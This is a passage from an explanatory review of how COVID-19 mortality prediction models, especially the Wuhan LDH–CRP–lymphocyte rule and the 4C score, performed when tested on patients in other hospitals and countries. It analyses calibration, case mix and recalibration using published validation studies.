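Here p is the probability of death, and the b values are weights that the team estimated from the 1,479 Tongji patients. The team acknowledged that limits can mislead when a patient's values are close to them. It also provided lookup tables so that doctors could find the risk without a computer. The team then tested the score on 141 patients at Jinyintan Hospital, also in Wuhan, and 432 at the Third People's Hospital of Shenzhen, more than 900 kilometres away. This was strictly external validation, unlike the original 110-patient test.

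At admission, the score placed 65.6% of Tongji patients in a low-risk group, 5.9% in a middle group and 28.5% in a high-risk group. Within 30 days, 1.8%, 12.5% and 53.7% of the patients in these groups died, respectively. Among the 829 patients with enough data for a comparison, the score's AUROC at admission was 0.955, compared with 0.813 for CURB-65, an established pneumonia score based on confusion, urea, breathing rate, blood pressure and age. The new score had an advantage because it was trained on these patients, while CURB-65 was developed years earlier on different people.

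For the other hospitals, the team reported AUROCs of over 0.90 in Jinyintan and 0.98 in Shenzhen up to 20 days ahead. The Shenzhen figure is based on only four deaths among 432 patients, whereas 58.1% of Jinyintan's patients died, so neither hospital was typical. The team also calculated these values by pooling samples backwards from the outcome, so the late samples, which are easier to classify, again had a large influence.

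The score thus fixed the problems of the yes-or-no output and the small training set, and the team tested it in other hospitals. It only partly fixed the choice of samples, because the team trained it on measurements from the ten days before death or discharge. This window is wider than the last sample alone, but still depends on knowing when the stay will end. The team's plots for Tongji showed almost perfect agreement between predicted and observed risks, but they also used samples from the last ten days, so they can't show whether a predicted risk of 30% on the day of admission is accurate.

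### A model from Wuhan and Würzburg

A different team, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), used admission samples from the start in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*. They used data from 1,352 patients at Union Hospital in Wuhan, of whom 131 died, and tested their model on 81 patients from the University Hospital of Würzburg in Germany. The model was a random forest. Like boosting, this method combines many trees, but it grows each one independently on a random sample of patients and combines their votes.

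Their five main features included LDH, C-reactive protein and lymphocyte percentage, the same three as at Tongji. The other two were the neutrophil count and α-hydroxybutyrate dehydrogenase, which is closely related to LDH. So a different method, applied to earlier samples from a second Wuhan hospital, selected much the same blood tests. This is probably the best evidence that Yan and colleagues chose useful measurements, even if their cutoffs were flawed.

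At admission, the model had an AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of more than 91% in the Wuhan patients. Because 90% of these patients survived, predicting survival for everyone would have been 90% accurate. Bai and colleagues repeated the random split and the training at least 15,000 times to find the most accurate model. The best result from so many attempts tends to overstate a model's performance in new patients.

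In Würzburg, the AUROC was 0.857. The German records lacked α-hydroxybutyrate dehydrogenase, so the test used only four of the model's five features. The German patients were nine years older on average, and only nine of them died. With so few deaths, the drop from 0.99 could reflect chance, the missing feature, the different patients or the optimistic selection in Wuhan. Nine deaths are too few to support Bai and colleagues' broad conclusion that the model is robust in different countries.

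Their study corrected the choice of samples more fully than the logistic-score study did, and added a hospital in another health system. It did not test the three limits of 365 U/l, 41.2 mg/l and 14.7%. When Chatterjee and colleagues applied those limits to hospital data, the AUROC was 0.63 in the Dutch data and 0.55 in the French data.

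## Tests of the Wuhan rule in Dutch and French hospitals

In 2021, two groups reported tests of the Wuhan rule on their own patients, in the journal that had published the rule. Quanjel and colleagues tested it on 305 people with COVID-19 in the Netherlands, of whom 61 (20%) died. Dupuis and colleagues tested it on 116 intensive care patients in France, of whom 42 (36%) died. The AUROCs that Chatterjee and colleagues reported, 0.63 for the Dutch patients and 0.55 for the French, come from these groups' public data. The French figure is close to chance, and both are far below the 0.868 that the rule reached in Wuhan. Barish, Bolourani and colleagues (2020) also tested the rule externally and concluded that its clinical utility was limited (*External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model*).

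### Counting the errors

Sensitivity and specificity, unlike the AUROC, show which kinds of mistakes a rule makes. Chatterjee and colleagues list a sensitivity of 0.924 and a specificity of 0.265 for the rule in the Dutch data, but these can't both be right if the AUROC is 0.633. A yes-or-no rule has only one threshold, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here would be 0.594.

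The numbers do fit together if 0.924 is the share of survival predictions that were correct and 0.265 is the share of death predictions that were correct. Let n be the number of Dutch patients for whom the rule predicted death. Of these, 26.5% died, as did 7.6% of the remaining patients, and the deaths must add up to 61:

$$0.265\,n + 0.076\,(305 - n) = 61$$

Solving for the counts gives about 200 predictions of death, 53 of them correct and 147 false. The rule missed the other 8 deaths. It correctly classified 86.9% of the patients who died and 39.8% of the survivors, and these two rates average 0.633, the published AUROC. The same method reproduces the published AUROCs for France and Wuhan. The counts below are reconstructions because the table omits them.

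| | Wuhan | Netherlands | France, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths the rule predicted | 144 of 154 | 53 of 61 | 39 of 42 |
| Deaths it missed | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Survivors it predicted would die | 38 of 190 | 147 of 244 | 61 of 74 |
| Precision of death predictions | 79% | 27% | 39% |

The labels matter because the table treats survivors as the positive group for its other models. If the same were true for the rule, the printed figures would mean that it missed almost three quarters of the Dutch deaths. In the reconstruction, the rule missed few deaths but predicted far more than occurred.

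In the Netherlands, the rule was right for 150 of 305 patients, or 49%. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 80%. In the French units, the rule predicted death for 100 of 116 patients. Of those 100, 39% died, compared with 36% of the whole group, so a prediction of death gave almost no information about whether a patient would die.

Part of the fall in precision comes from the lower death rate in the Netherlands. If the rule had kept its Wuhan recall and false-positive rate, it would have made about 57 correct and 49 false predictions of death among the Dutch patients, a precision of 54%. The rest of the fall, from 54% to 27%, comes from a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to 60%.

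Accuracy fell less for predictions of survival, which were correct for 92% of the Dutch patients who received them, compared with 94% in Wuhan, although survival was also more common in the Netherlands. Such a prediction could have given a Dutch doctor some reassurance, since it lowered a patient's estimated risk of death from 20% to about 8%. But only a third of the patients received one, so these predictions would have been little help to a hospital short of intensive care beds.

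### Why so many survivors crossed the limits

The median blood results explain most of the false predictions.

| Median | Wuhan | Netherlands | France, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDH in survivors (U/l) | 251 | 314 | 389 |
| LDH in patients who died (U/l) | 558 | 443 | 493 |
| C-reactive protein in survivors (mg/l) | 19 | 66 | 136 |
| C-reactive protein in patients who died (mg/l) | 113 | 107 | 146 |
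| Lymphocytes in survivors (%) | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Lymphocytes in patients who died (%) | 6 | 11 | 9 |

For a survivor with the median Wuhan results, the rule predicts survival because LDH is 251 U/l, well below the limit of 365 U/l, and C-reactive protein is 19 mg/l, below the limit of 41.2 mg/l. A survivor with the median Dutch results also has LDH below the limit, but C-reactive protein is too high, so the prediction depends on the lymphocyte percentage. This is 15%, barely above the limit of 14.7%, so the rule predicts survival. For a survivor with the median French results, the rule predicts death at the first step because LDH is too high.

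These values also suggest that the rule would have been harder to fix for the French units than for the Dutch hospitals. In the Netherlands, all three tests still differed clearly between survivors and patients who died, so the blood results were informative but the rule's limits suited these patients poorly. In the French units, only LDH differed clearly, while C-reactive protein and lymphocyte percentage were almost the same in both groups (p = 0.65 for each). The rule's second and third questions, which use those two tests, therefore could not have worked well there with any limits.

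Moving the LDH limit would have helped only a little. A limit of about 440 U/l would have put roughly half of the Dutch patients who died above it, along with about a quarter of the survivors. In France, the limit would have had to be 515 U/l to leave only a quarter of the survivors above it, and more than half of the patients who died were below that.

The Dutch and French patients may not have been unusual. Chatterjee and colleagues trained their own models on another 1,359 patients, and the median LDH among survivors who had it measured was 365 U/l, exactly the cutoff in the rule's first step. The rule would have predicted death for about half of those survivors from LDH alone. In a further group of 356 Italian patients, survivors had a median C-reactive protein of about 70 mg/l, close to the Dutch value.

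The Wuhan survivors had much milder results, plausibly because Yan and colleagues could use only patients whose outcome was already known. Survivors who recovered quickly were therefore more likely to be included than those who recovered after weeks of severe illness. Such data would contain few survivors with high LDH, so a tree trained on them would predict death for patients with high LDH.

Training on last blood samples probably added to the problem, but it can't explain the difference between the three AUROCs. The Wuhan medians in this comparison are too high to come from last samples, for which Ferreira found a median LDH of 261 U/l across all patients. So Chatterjee and colleagues probably used early samples in Wuhan too, and the rule still did much better there than in Europe.

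### Comparison with age

Age alone did better than the rule in the Dutch data, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.633 (p < 0.001). As in Wuhan, the AUROC favours age over a yes-or-no rule, but here the age-only model also made better yes-or-no predictions. It identified 56 of the 61 deaths, three more than the rule, and falsely predicted 102 deaths, compared with the rule's 147.

In the French data, age had an AUROC of 0.645 and the rule 0.552, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.135). Age identified only 30 of the 42 deaths, but with about half as many false predictions as the rule (31). The French patients were all ill enough for intensive care, and age, like the rule, was less able to separate those who died from those who survived.

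Chatterjee and colleagues also built a model for use across all their datasets, so they could choose only from age, sex, LDH and C-reactive protein. Its AUROC was 0.909 in Wuhan, 0.806 in the Netherlands and 0.664 in France. In the Dutch data, the model was a small but statistically significant improvement on age alone. A model that includes age and has no sharp limits can therefore perform reasonably well on the same Dutch patients. In the French units, the improvement on age alone was only 0.019 and could easily be due to chance.

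### Tests in New Delhi and Chicago

Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, tried the rule at two COVID-19 hospitals in New Delhi. They had records for 841 patients, but only 120 had all three blood tests the rule requires. The hospitals did not routinely order these tests. The 120 may have been sicker than the rest, if doctors ordered more tests for patients they were worried about.

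The Delhi hospitals measured LDH with a method whose normal range is 240 to 480 U/l, almost twice as high as the range at Tongji. A healthy person could have a result of 400 U/l by this method, and the unadjusted rule would predict that they would die. Makhija and colleagues therefore converted their values to the Tongji scale before applying the rule, and any error in the conversion would have affected the results.

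The rule correctly classified 22 of 25 patients who died (88%) and 62 of 95 survivors (65%), giving an AUROC of 0.77. Among survivors, it was right for 21 of 23 with mild disease, 31 of 42 with moderate disease and only 10 of 30 with severe disease. The rule seems to detect severe illness better than it distinguishes the severely ill patients who will die from those who will recover. That would also explain why it did so badly in French intensive care.

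The Delhi and Dutch results do not contradict each other when both are counted in the same way. The rule identified 88% of deaths in Delhi and, in the reconstruction, 87% in the Netherlands. Its predictions of death were correct only 40% of the time in Delhi and 27% in the Netherlands. Makhija and colleagues thought that their results showed the opposite trend to the Dutch ones, with the rule good at predicting death in Delhi and poor at it in the Netherlands. The same group's later article, *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2022), continued the confusion by reporting the 65% for survivors as the rule's accuracy in predicting "severity".

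Makhija and colleagues suggested that access to care, age and genetics, among other causes, might explain the difference from Wuhan. A gene variant linked to LDH levels is more common in South Asia (frequency 0.21) than in East Asia (0.13), but they did not show that it changes LDH enough to affect the rule's predictions. Differences in illness and treatment seem more likely explanations.

A second Indian study, *COVID-19 Risk Stratification and Mortality Prediction in Hospitalized Indian Patients* (Alle, Kanakan and colleagues, 2022), tested a different model trained on the Wuhan data. This was the small neural network that Karthikeyan and colleagues had built from the three blood tests, neutrophils and age. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% in Wuhan to 58% on 3,092 sets of results from another New Delhi hospital group. Some of this loss may come from missing data, since the researchers accepted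 any set with at least three of the five inputs and estimated the rest.

The network made the same kind of error as the rule. It was right for about 85% of the results from patients who died and about 50% of those from survivors. Alle and colleagues call these figures precision, but they conclude that many patients expected to die had survived, which makes sense only if the figures are shares of each outcome group. They also found that blood results were similar in both cities for patients who died but differed much more for survivors. Almost no Wuhan survivor had LDH above 800 U/l, but some Delhi survivors had about 1,000 U/l.

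Alle and colleagues suggested that steroids might have saved some of these patients. Doctors gave steroids to 62% of the study's 544 patients, and other research had found that dexamethasone reduces deaths among people who need oxygen. An effective treatment weakens the link between bad blood results and death, so a model trained before its introduction will predict too many deaths. The Delhi data can't establish that steroids had this effect, because doctors chose who received them, and steroids also raise the share of neutrophils and lower that of lymphocytes.

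In *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients using both local and published models*, Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.79) for the rule in Chicago. They blamed the rule's first question, which uses an LDH limit of 365 U/l, because the average LDH among their test patients was 386 U/l. That average exaggerates the problem, since a few extreme values raised it. In their whole group, the median was 297 U/l and a quarter of patients had more than 417 U/l, so between a quarter and a half were above the limit.

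Ma, Ng and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic model of age, LDH and C-reactive protein on admission results from 292 patients at another Wuhan hospital, about 20% of whom died. The model, described in *Development and validation of prognosis model of mortality risk in patients with COVID-19*, reached an AUROC of 0.89 in Chicago. This makes it less likely that a general difference between Chinese and American patients caused the rule's poor result. The choice of patients and samples, the rule's sharp cutoffs and its omission of age are more likely causes.

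### The same blood markers in Brescia

An Italian study shows how much performance can change within one hospital. In *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022) mainly studied a protein that nerve cells release when damaged. For comparison, they built a model from age, sex, LDH, C-reactive protein and the lymphocyte count. This model shows whether the kinds of measurement used in the Wuhan rule remain useful when the patients change. It does not test the rule itself, because they estimated new weights and used the number of lymphocytes instead of their percentage.

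They trained the model on 30 patients from Brescia: 10 with moderate disease, 10 who were critically ill but survived, and 10 who died. The AUROC was 0.91. It was 0.88 with the first samples from a second group of only 20 critically ill patients. It fell to 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75) in a third group, who were also critically ill and whose average age was in the seventies.

Only 62 of the 288 patients in the third group had all the blood results, and a model with five inputs trained on 30 people will almost certainly overfit. Even so, the result resembles the French one. In the third group, age and sex alone reached only 0.57, so these patients were hard to rank with any of the available information. All three groups came from the same hospital, so national differences can't explain the fall.

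### What readability contributed

The Wuhan rule was easy to test because doctors in several countries could read it and apply it without obtaining any software. Galanter and colleagues found 41 papers with relevant models but could apply only 8 of the models to their patients, in some cases because the papers left out the numbers needed to calculate a prediction. The Wuhan rule was one of the 8. The other 7 were logistic models, however, so publishing an equation allowed testing just as well as publishing a tree.

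The tree's readability also made its errors easy to trace. Anyone can run a typical Dutch survivor's results through it and find the question where the prediction goes wrong. But this requires data on survivors in the new hospital, and with such data Alle and colleagues reached much the same explanation for the errors of a neural network that nobody can read. Both models were trained on the same Wuhan patients, and both predicted death for too many survivors elsewhere.

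Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.453 for the rule among their Wuhan patients, which would mean that patients predicted to die were slightly less likely to die than the others. That is hard to believe, because high LDH and C-reactive protein strongly predicted death in the same data. Ma and colleagues describe the rule's third input as the lymphocyte count instead of the lymphocyte percentage, so they may not have tested the published rule.

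A Dutch doctor could not have foreseen the false predictions by reading the tree. Each question is medically sensible, and in the Dutch data patients who died had higher LDH, higher C-reactive protein and fewer lymphocytes. But the tree does not show how ill the survivors were in the data used to set its limits. A hospital could have found the problem by applying the three questions to the admission results of 50 recent survivors. At the Dutch error rate, the rule would have predicted death for about 30 of them.

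## Comparisons of many COVID-19 models on the same patients

When a model does badly in a new hospital, either the model is poor or the patients there are unusually hard to rank by risk of death. Testing one model can't show which, but testing many on the same patients can, because the case mix, death rate, laboratory methods and treatments are then the same for all of them. If one model reaches an AUROC of 0.80 and another 0.65, differences between patients can't explain the gap. If all of them do badly, the hospital's records probably contain too little information about who will die.

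Comparing models on one group of patients can't show that the best model there would also be best elsewhere. The comparison can include only models whose formulas are public and whose inputs the hospital recorded. And when researchers test 20 or 30 models, the top model's lead may be partly due to luck.

### How few models passed the living review

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, set out to judge every published COVID-19 prediction model. They updated this living review as new studies appeared. The final version, from 2022, covers research up to February 2021.

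At least two reviewers assessed each study with PROBAST, a checklist for risk of bias, which is the risk that a study's design or analysis distorted a model's measured performance. In its four parts, reviewers ask whether the patients resemble those the model is meant for, whether the predictors would be available when the model is used, whether the study measured the outcome properly, and whether the analysis was sound. A serious problem in any one part is enough to rate the overall risk of bias as high.

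The final count of 606 entries on prognosis included 381 new models and 225 tests of existing ones, though people often cite 606 as the number of models. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and only 29 at low risk, of which 7 were new models and 22 were external tests.

The analysis was rated at high risk of bias in 87% of entries, compared with 18% for the choice of patients, 17% for the outcome and 4% for the predictors. The median sample for a new model was 414 patients, and the median number of patients with the outcome was 74. Only about a quarter of the entries had a calibration plot. Some studies also excluded patients who had neither died nor recovered by the end of the study, as Yan and colleagues did in Wuhan. In 151 entries, the analysis was the only part without a low-risk rating, so better statistics on the same data might have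 been enough to make the whole entry low-risk.

A model rated at high risk of bias may still be good, but readers shouldn't trust its published performance. The 4C Mortality Score, a British points score, had only an unclear rating but later outperformed almost every rival. Still, the reported figures look inflated. The median reported AUROC for models of death was 0.83, while values in the 22 external tests at low risk of bias ranged from 0.56 to 0.78.

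All 22 of those tests come from one study, *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020), which used records of 411 patients at a London hospital. Of these patients, 115 died and 180 deteriorated. The best models for predicting death were one by Xie and colleagues, which uses age, LDH, lymphocyte count and oxygen saturation, and REMS, an emergency score that predates the pandemic. The best for predicting deterioration were a model by Carr and colleagues and NEWS2, a score based on vital signs.

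With 115 deaths, an AUROC of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.82. Because every model was tested on the same patients, the differences between models are more certain than this interval suggests, but the order of the top few could easily change in another London hospital. The review's well-conducted external tests all used a single group of patients from the first months of the pandemic.

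### Eight models in 18 countries

De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) addressed this weakness in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* by collecting the individual records of about 47,000 hospital patients from 18 countries. With these records rather than just published summaries, they could calculate every model's predictions in the same way. They divided the patients into 27 groups, most of them a single hospital or country, measured each model's performance in each group, and averaged the results across groups. This kept the Mexican registry, which supplied 60% of the patients, from dominating the results.

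They tested eight models, all built with some form of regression. The table shows the four that ranked patients best.

| Model | Groups tested | AUROC in its developers' own validation | Pooled AUROC | Likely AUROC in a new group | Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model | 24 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
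| Xie model | 9 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Hu model | 16 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41–0.92 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The likely range of AUROC in a new group is a 95% prediction interval. It includes the real variation between places as well as the uncertainty about the average, whereas a confidence interval describes only that uncertainty and shrinks as more groups join the study. The prediction interval is therefore more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model. The Hu model's interval runs from worse than chance to excellent. The model came from Tongji Hospital, like the Wuhan rule, and combines age with C-reactive protein, the lymphocyte count and D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting.

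Only the 4C score performed as well as its developers had reported. It was developed with data from 35,463 patients. Each of the other three models was developed with data from fewer than 300, according to the list that Galanter and colleagues compiled for their Chicago study. These three models' slopes, all well below 1, also suggest overfitting.

Calibration varied much more than ranking. The Xie model was almost perfect on average, with 96 deaths for every 100 it predicted, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The prediction interval for this ratio in a new group runs from 0.21 to 4.28, so a hospital might see a fifth of the predicted deaths or more than four times as many. The model's slope of 0.45 also means that its predicted risks for individual patients were too extreme.

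The eight models were not all tested on the same patients, because no dataset contained all the predictors. De Jong and colleagues could test the 4C score in only 6 of the 27 groups, and they suggest that hard-to-obtain inputs may limit its use. To make the comparison fairer, they used a regression to estimate how each model would have performed in every country. The 4C score was still the best at ranking patients by risk. The regression assumes that a country where prediction is harder lowers every model's performance by the same amount, which may not be true. Some countries also contributed very little data. Israel had the highest estimated AUROC, but its group contained only 25 patients, two of whom died.

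The same method showed that seven of the eight models predicted too many deaths in some countries and too few in others. No single correction could therefore fix any one of these models everywhere. De Jong and colleagues recommend that each country or hospital adjust the intercept and slope of any of the eight models before using it.

### Intensive care patients and people over 70

The French tests of the Wuhan rule suggested that it is hard to rank patients by risk when all of them are severely ill. Meijs, van Kuijk and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting COVID-19 prognosis in the ICU remained challenging*, found the same with nine models and scores. Their 551 patients entered seven ICUs in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany between March and August 2020, and 36% died in the ICU.

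The 4C score, the Wang clinical model and the Spanish COVID-19 score SEIMC had the highest AUROC, 0.70. CURB-65, the older pneumonia score, reached 0.68. APACHE II and SOFA, designed for intensive care, reached only 0.65 and 0.62. Two models from China had the lowest AUROC, 0.53, which is close to guessing.

Meijs and colleagues could check calibration for five of the nine models, because the other four lacked the numbers needed to calculate a risk. Average predicted mortality ranged from 9 percentage points too low, for APACHE II, to 6 points too high. The 4C score's predictions were only 1 point too low on average, but the error differed so much between the three countries that the confidence interval ran from 19 points too low to 17 points too high, so a German unit could not have relied on the average.

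Selection before admission to intensive care probably explains much of why the models ranked patients poorly. Patients with mild illness did not need intensive care, and doctors often did not admit the oldest and frailest. The remaining patients resembled one another in the features that the models use. The models could still work in an emergency department, where the full range of patients arrives, but the low AUROCs show that a score that works there may be of little help in predicting who will survive intensive care.

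Meijs and colleagues' choice of models also limits what their results can show. They started with 238 models from an earlier version of the living review, of which 64 had a suitable purpose and outcome. They dropped 43 of those because the papers lacked a complete formula or because the models used machine learning. They dropped another 14 because these needed information that was irrelevant in intensive care, not routinely available or missing for more than half of the patients. They then added APACHE II and SEIMC to the seven that remained. Because they excluded machine-learning models, their study doesn't show how a boosted model would have done.

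Older patients are hard to rank by risk for a similar reason, because the group lacks the young people whose survival is easiest to predict. In *External validation of six COVID-19 prognostic models for predicting mortality risk*, Zahra, van Smeden and colleagues (2024) used records of 14,092 Dutch people aged 70 or over from hospitals, general practices and nursing homes. In the hospitals, the six models had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.71, and the 4C score did best. The calibration slopes ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, so every model gave risks that were too extreme.

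The correction needed to remove a model's average error ranged from −1.45 to +7.46 in log-odds. Adding 7.46 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1,700, so the model needing that correction would give a risk of roughly 0.02% to a patient whose real risk was 25%. Differences between patients can hardly cause an error that large. A mistake in units or an incomplete published formula seems more likely, and de Jong and colleagues had to reconstruct the intercepts of two models from charts.

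Zahra and colleagues tested one model, GAL-COVID-19, in all three settings, and it predicted too many deaths in each. Their abstract gives the same ranges of AUROC and slope for this model across settings as it gives for all six models in hospitals. One set may be a copying error, so the claim that GAL-COVID-19 performed similarly everywhere needs some caution.

The Dutch team also had trouble finding models it could test. Its plan, *A study protocol of external validation of eight COVID-19 prognostic models*, began with 15 models at low or unclear risk of bias and dropped five because the datasets lacked their inputs. Those five included the PRIEST score, for emergency departments, and two of the QCovid models, for the general population. Wynants and colleagues had rated all three at low risk of bias. A comparison can therefore leave out some of the best-made models because other hospitals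 don't collect the information those models need.

### Paris, São Paulo and patients without a score

Lombardi, Azoyan and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of prognostic scores for COVID-19*, tested even more models, applying 32 scores to 14,343 patients from 39 university hospitals in and around Paris. Of these scores, 23 were developed for COVID-19 and 9 for other illnesses. Within 30 days, about 2,600 patients (18%) had died in hospital, so chance had far less influence on the order of the scores than in the London study. According to NEJM Journal Watch, none of the 32 scores was highly accurate at predicting either death alone or the combined outcome of death or transfer to intensive care.

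The older scores serve as a benchmark, because a new score should at least do better than the one doctors already use for pneumonia. *Community-acquired pneumonia severity assessment tools*, a comparison of 11 scores in São Paulo and Barcelona, found that the recent COVID-19 scores did about as well as the standard pneumonia ones. All 11 were poor at predicting admission to intensive care within a week, with AUROCs below 0.65.

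In the Chicago comparison by Galanter and colleagues, which included the Wuhan rule, the eight published models could not, on average, produce a prediction for 27% of the patients because doctors had not ordered all the necessary blood tests. The figure for published models in general is probably higher, since Galanter and colleagues had already excluded any model that could score 60% of patients or fewer.

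Doctors' testing habits also changed within a few months at this one hospital. LDH results were missing for 16.5% of patients admitted before 9 May 2020 and for 27.5% of those admitted afterwards, while the share missing D-dimer results fell from 41% to 28%. A model's coverage can therefore rise or fall without any change in the patients.

The missing results also weaken the comparison. Galanter and colleagues did not fill them in, so they judged each model only on patients who had the tests it required, and those patients differed between models. If doctors order LDH mainly for people who look ill, models that need LDH are tested on a sicker and more uniform group. The AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, but the test group contained only 207 patients and 21 deaths. Galanter and colleagues compared the models by AUROC alone and did not assess calibration.

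De Jong and colleagues used multiple imputation to avoid excluding patients with missing data. They filled each gap 50 times with plausible values based on the patient's other data, then combined the 50 sets of results. This makes comparisons in research fairer, but doctors still have to decide what to do when a score requires a blood test that nobody has ordered.

### An exchange of models between New York and the Netherlands

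*Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly than most studies that a model can still rank patients well by risk in a new place even when its predicted risks are inaccurate there. The study tested two models, one from the New York area and one from the Netherlands, in both places. The Northwell COVID-19 Survival model (NOCOS) came from data on 12,163 patients at 12 hospitals in the New York area. COVID Outcome Prediction in the Emergency Department (COPE) came from data on 5,831 patients at four Dutch hospitals. Both are regression models that use information from the patient's arrival, such as age, vital signs and blood tests.

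The training patients arrived in the first wave, between March and August 2020. The 2,137 test patients in New York and 3,252 in the Netherlands arrived between September and December. About 10% of the test patients in each place died within 28 days or moved to a hospice.

| Model and test patients | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
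| COPE, Netherlands | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.8 points |
| COPE, New York | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.82 | 2.9 points |
| NOCOS, New York | 0.77 | −0.50 | 1.33 | 5.1 points |
| NOCOS, Netherlands | 0.81 | −0.39 | 1.55 | 4.0 points |

The AUROCs depended more on the patients than on the model. Both models had AUROCs about 0.04 higher in the Dutch patients, while the two models differed by only 0.01 in either place. The comparison shows that the Dutch patients were easier to rank. Someone who had tested NOCOS only in the Netherlands might have concluded that the model itself had improved.

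The predicted risks were much less stable. COPE's were nearly perfect in later Dutch patients and moderately too high in New York. NOCOS's were too high in both places, including the hospitals that had supplied its training data. Its average error of 5.1 percentage points there is large when only 10% of patients die.

The first wave in New York explains much of this. In that wave, 21.0% of the New York patients died, twice the rate of the second wave. In the Netherlands, mortality hardly changed between waves (10.8% and 10.0%). Van Klaveren and colleagues suggest that the strain on New York's hospitals prolonged the early excess of deaths, and that treatment then improved as doctors gained experience and new drugs.

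Both teams had tried to prepare for such changes by including the date of admission in the model and then fixing it at the end of the first wave, so that predictions would reflect the most recent death rate. This worked well in the Netherlands. A version of COPE trained only on patients from March 2020 predicted a death rate 7.1 points too high for the second wave. Training on the whole first wave cut the error to 2.3 points, and adding the date cut it to 0.5. The same steps did little for NOCOS, whose error went from 7.1 points to 7.2 and then to 5.2; a correction for time can only continue a trend already visible in the training data.

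Van Klaveren and colleagues then recalibrated both models to the second-wave patients and measured net benefit. Recalibration helped a great deal in New York. Before it, using COPE to select patients at thresholds above 35% would have done more harm than selecting nobody, and afterwards the two models were about equally useful. Recalibration made little difference in the Netherlands, where COPE needed hardly any correction and NOCOS gained little even though its predicted risks had been too high.

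Recalibration could also make a model less useful. The team repeated the exercise with models for admission to intensive care in the Netherlands and for mechanical ventilation in New York. For the Dutch patients, recalibrating either model lowered its net benefit at thresholds below about 30%, where the models had been useful. Van Klaveren and colleagues think that adjusting only an intercept and a slope was too crude to correct these errors.

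Admission to intensive care also differs from death as an outcome because it depends on a decision by staff. Among Dutch patients over 70, older patients were less likely to enter intensive care because hospitals tended not to admit them. The team therefore tested the models that predict admission only on younger patients. Such models partly predict local policy, so adjusting their average risk will not make them work in a hospital with a different policy.

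These recalibration results are close to a best case, because the team recalibrated the models on the same patients it then used to measure the benefit. A hospital in the middle of a new wave would have to use patients whose outcomes it already knew, and their death rate might no longer match that of current patients.

### The 4C score and its boosted comparator

The 4C Mortality Score ranked first or tied for first in the pooled international study, in intensive care and among older Dutch hospital patients. It adds up points for age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, level of consciousness, urea and C-reactive protein. Knight and colleagues built it with a regression that drops weak predictors, then rounded the weights to whole numbers so doctors could add them up by hand.

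The 4C Mortality Score has also transferred to individual hospitals. In Switzerland, *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* reports that the score ranked patients by risk well, even though the hospital had to leave out urea. It predicted too many deaths at first, but adjusting the baseline risk was enough to correct this. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* reports that it did better than four older scores in seven Colombian emergency departments. But it overestimated risk for patients with middle and high scores and underestimated it for those with low scores, and the fit was especially poor after doctors began to use corticosteroids. Lowering every patient's risk by the same amount, as in Switzerland, would have made the predictions for patients with low scores even less accurate.

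The score probably succeeded more because of its data than because of its simplicity, since the Wuhan rule was just as simple and failed. The score's data came from tens of thousands of patients in 260 hospitals, so it could not easily be fitted to the practices of one laboratory or admissions office.

Knight and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted trees on their data to see how much accuracy the points score lost. The trees ranked patients only slightly better. This agrees with Rudin's view that readable models lose little accuracy on tables of meaningful features. However, the comparison used only British hospitals, so it doesn't show which model would have lost more accuracy in Mexico or Colombia.

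In Chicago, Galanter and colleagues tried XGBoost, LightGBM and four other methods on their first 309 patients. A random forest did best, with an AUROC for death of 0.98 in the patients used to train it and 0.84 in later patients. The three-variable logistic model that Ma and colleagues had built in Wuhan reached 0.89 in the same hospital without any local training. The difference could be due to chance, but the local model clearly offered no great advantage. With 38 deaths to learn from, a flexible method was unlikely to find patterns that a simple formula would miss.

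Otherwise, the large comparisons contain almost no evidence on boosting. The eight models in the international study were all developed with regression. Meijs and colleagues excluded machine learning, and the published models in Chicago were seven logistic formulas and the Wuhan tree. One reason is that a logistic model can be printed in one line, whereas a boosted model has to come as a computer file. Wynants and colleagues found that only 9 of the 381 new models came with software from their developers. So the simple scores did about as well as any model that outsiders could test, but most boosted models were not in the comparisons. COVID-PRECISE's *Living Review*, a plain summary by the group behind the review, notes that all types of models were prone to bias, including advanced artificial intelligence.

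### How much age predicts by itself

In the London study, Gupta and colleagues also compared the 22 models with single measurements. None of the models consistently gave a higher net benefit for predicting death than the patient's age alone. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that age outperformed the Wuhan rule in Dutch patients.

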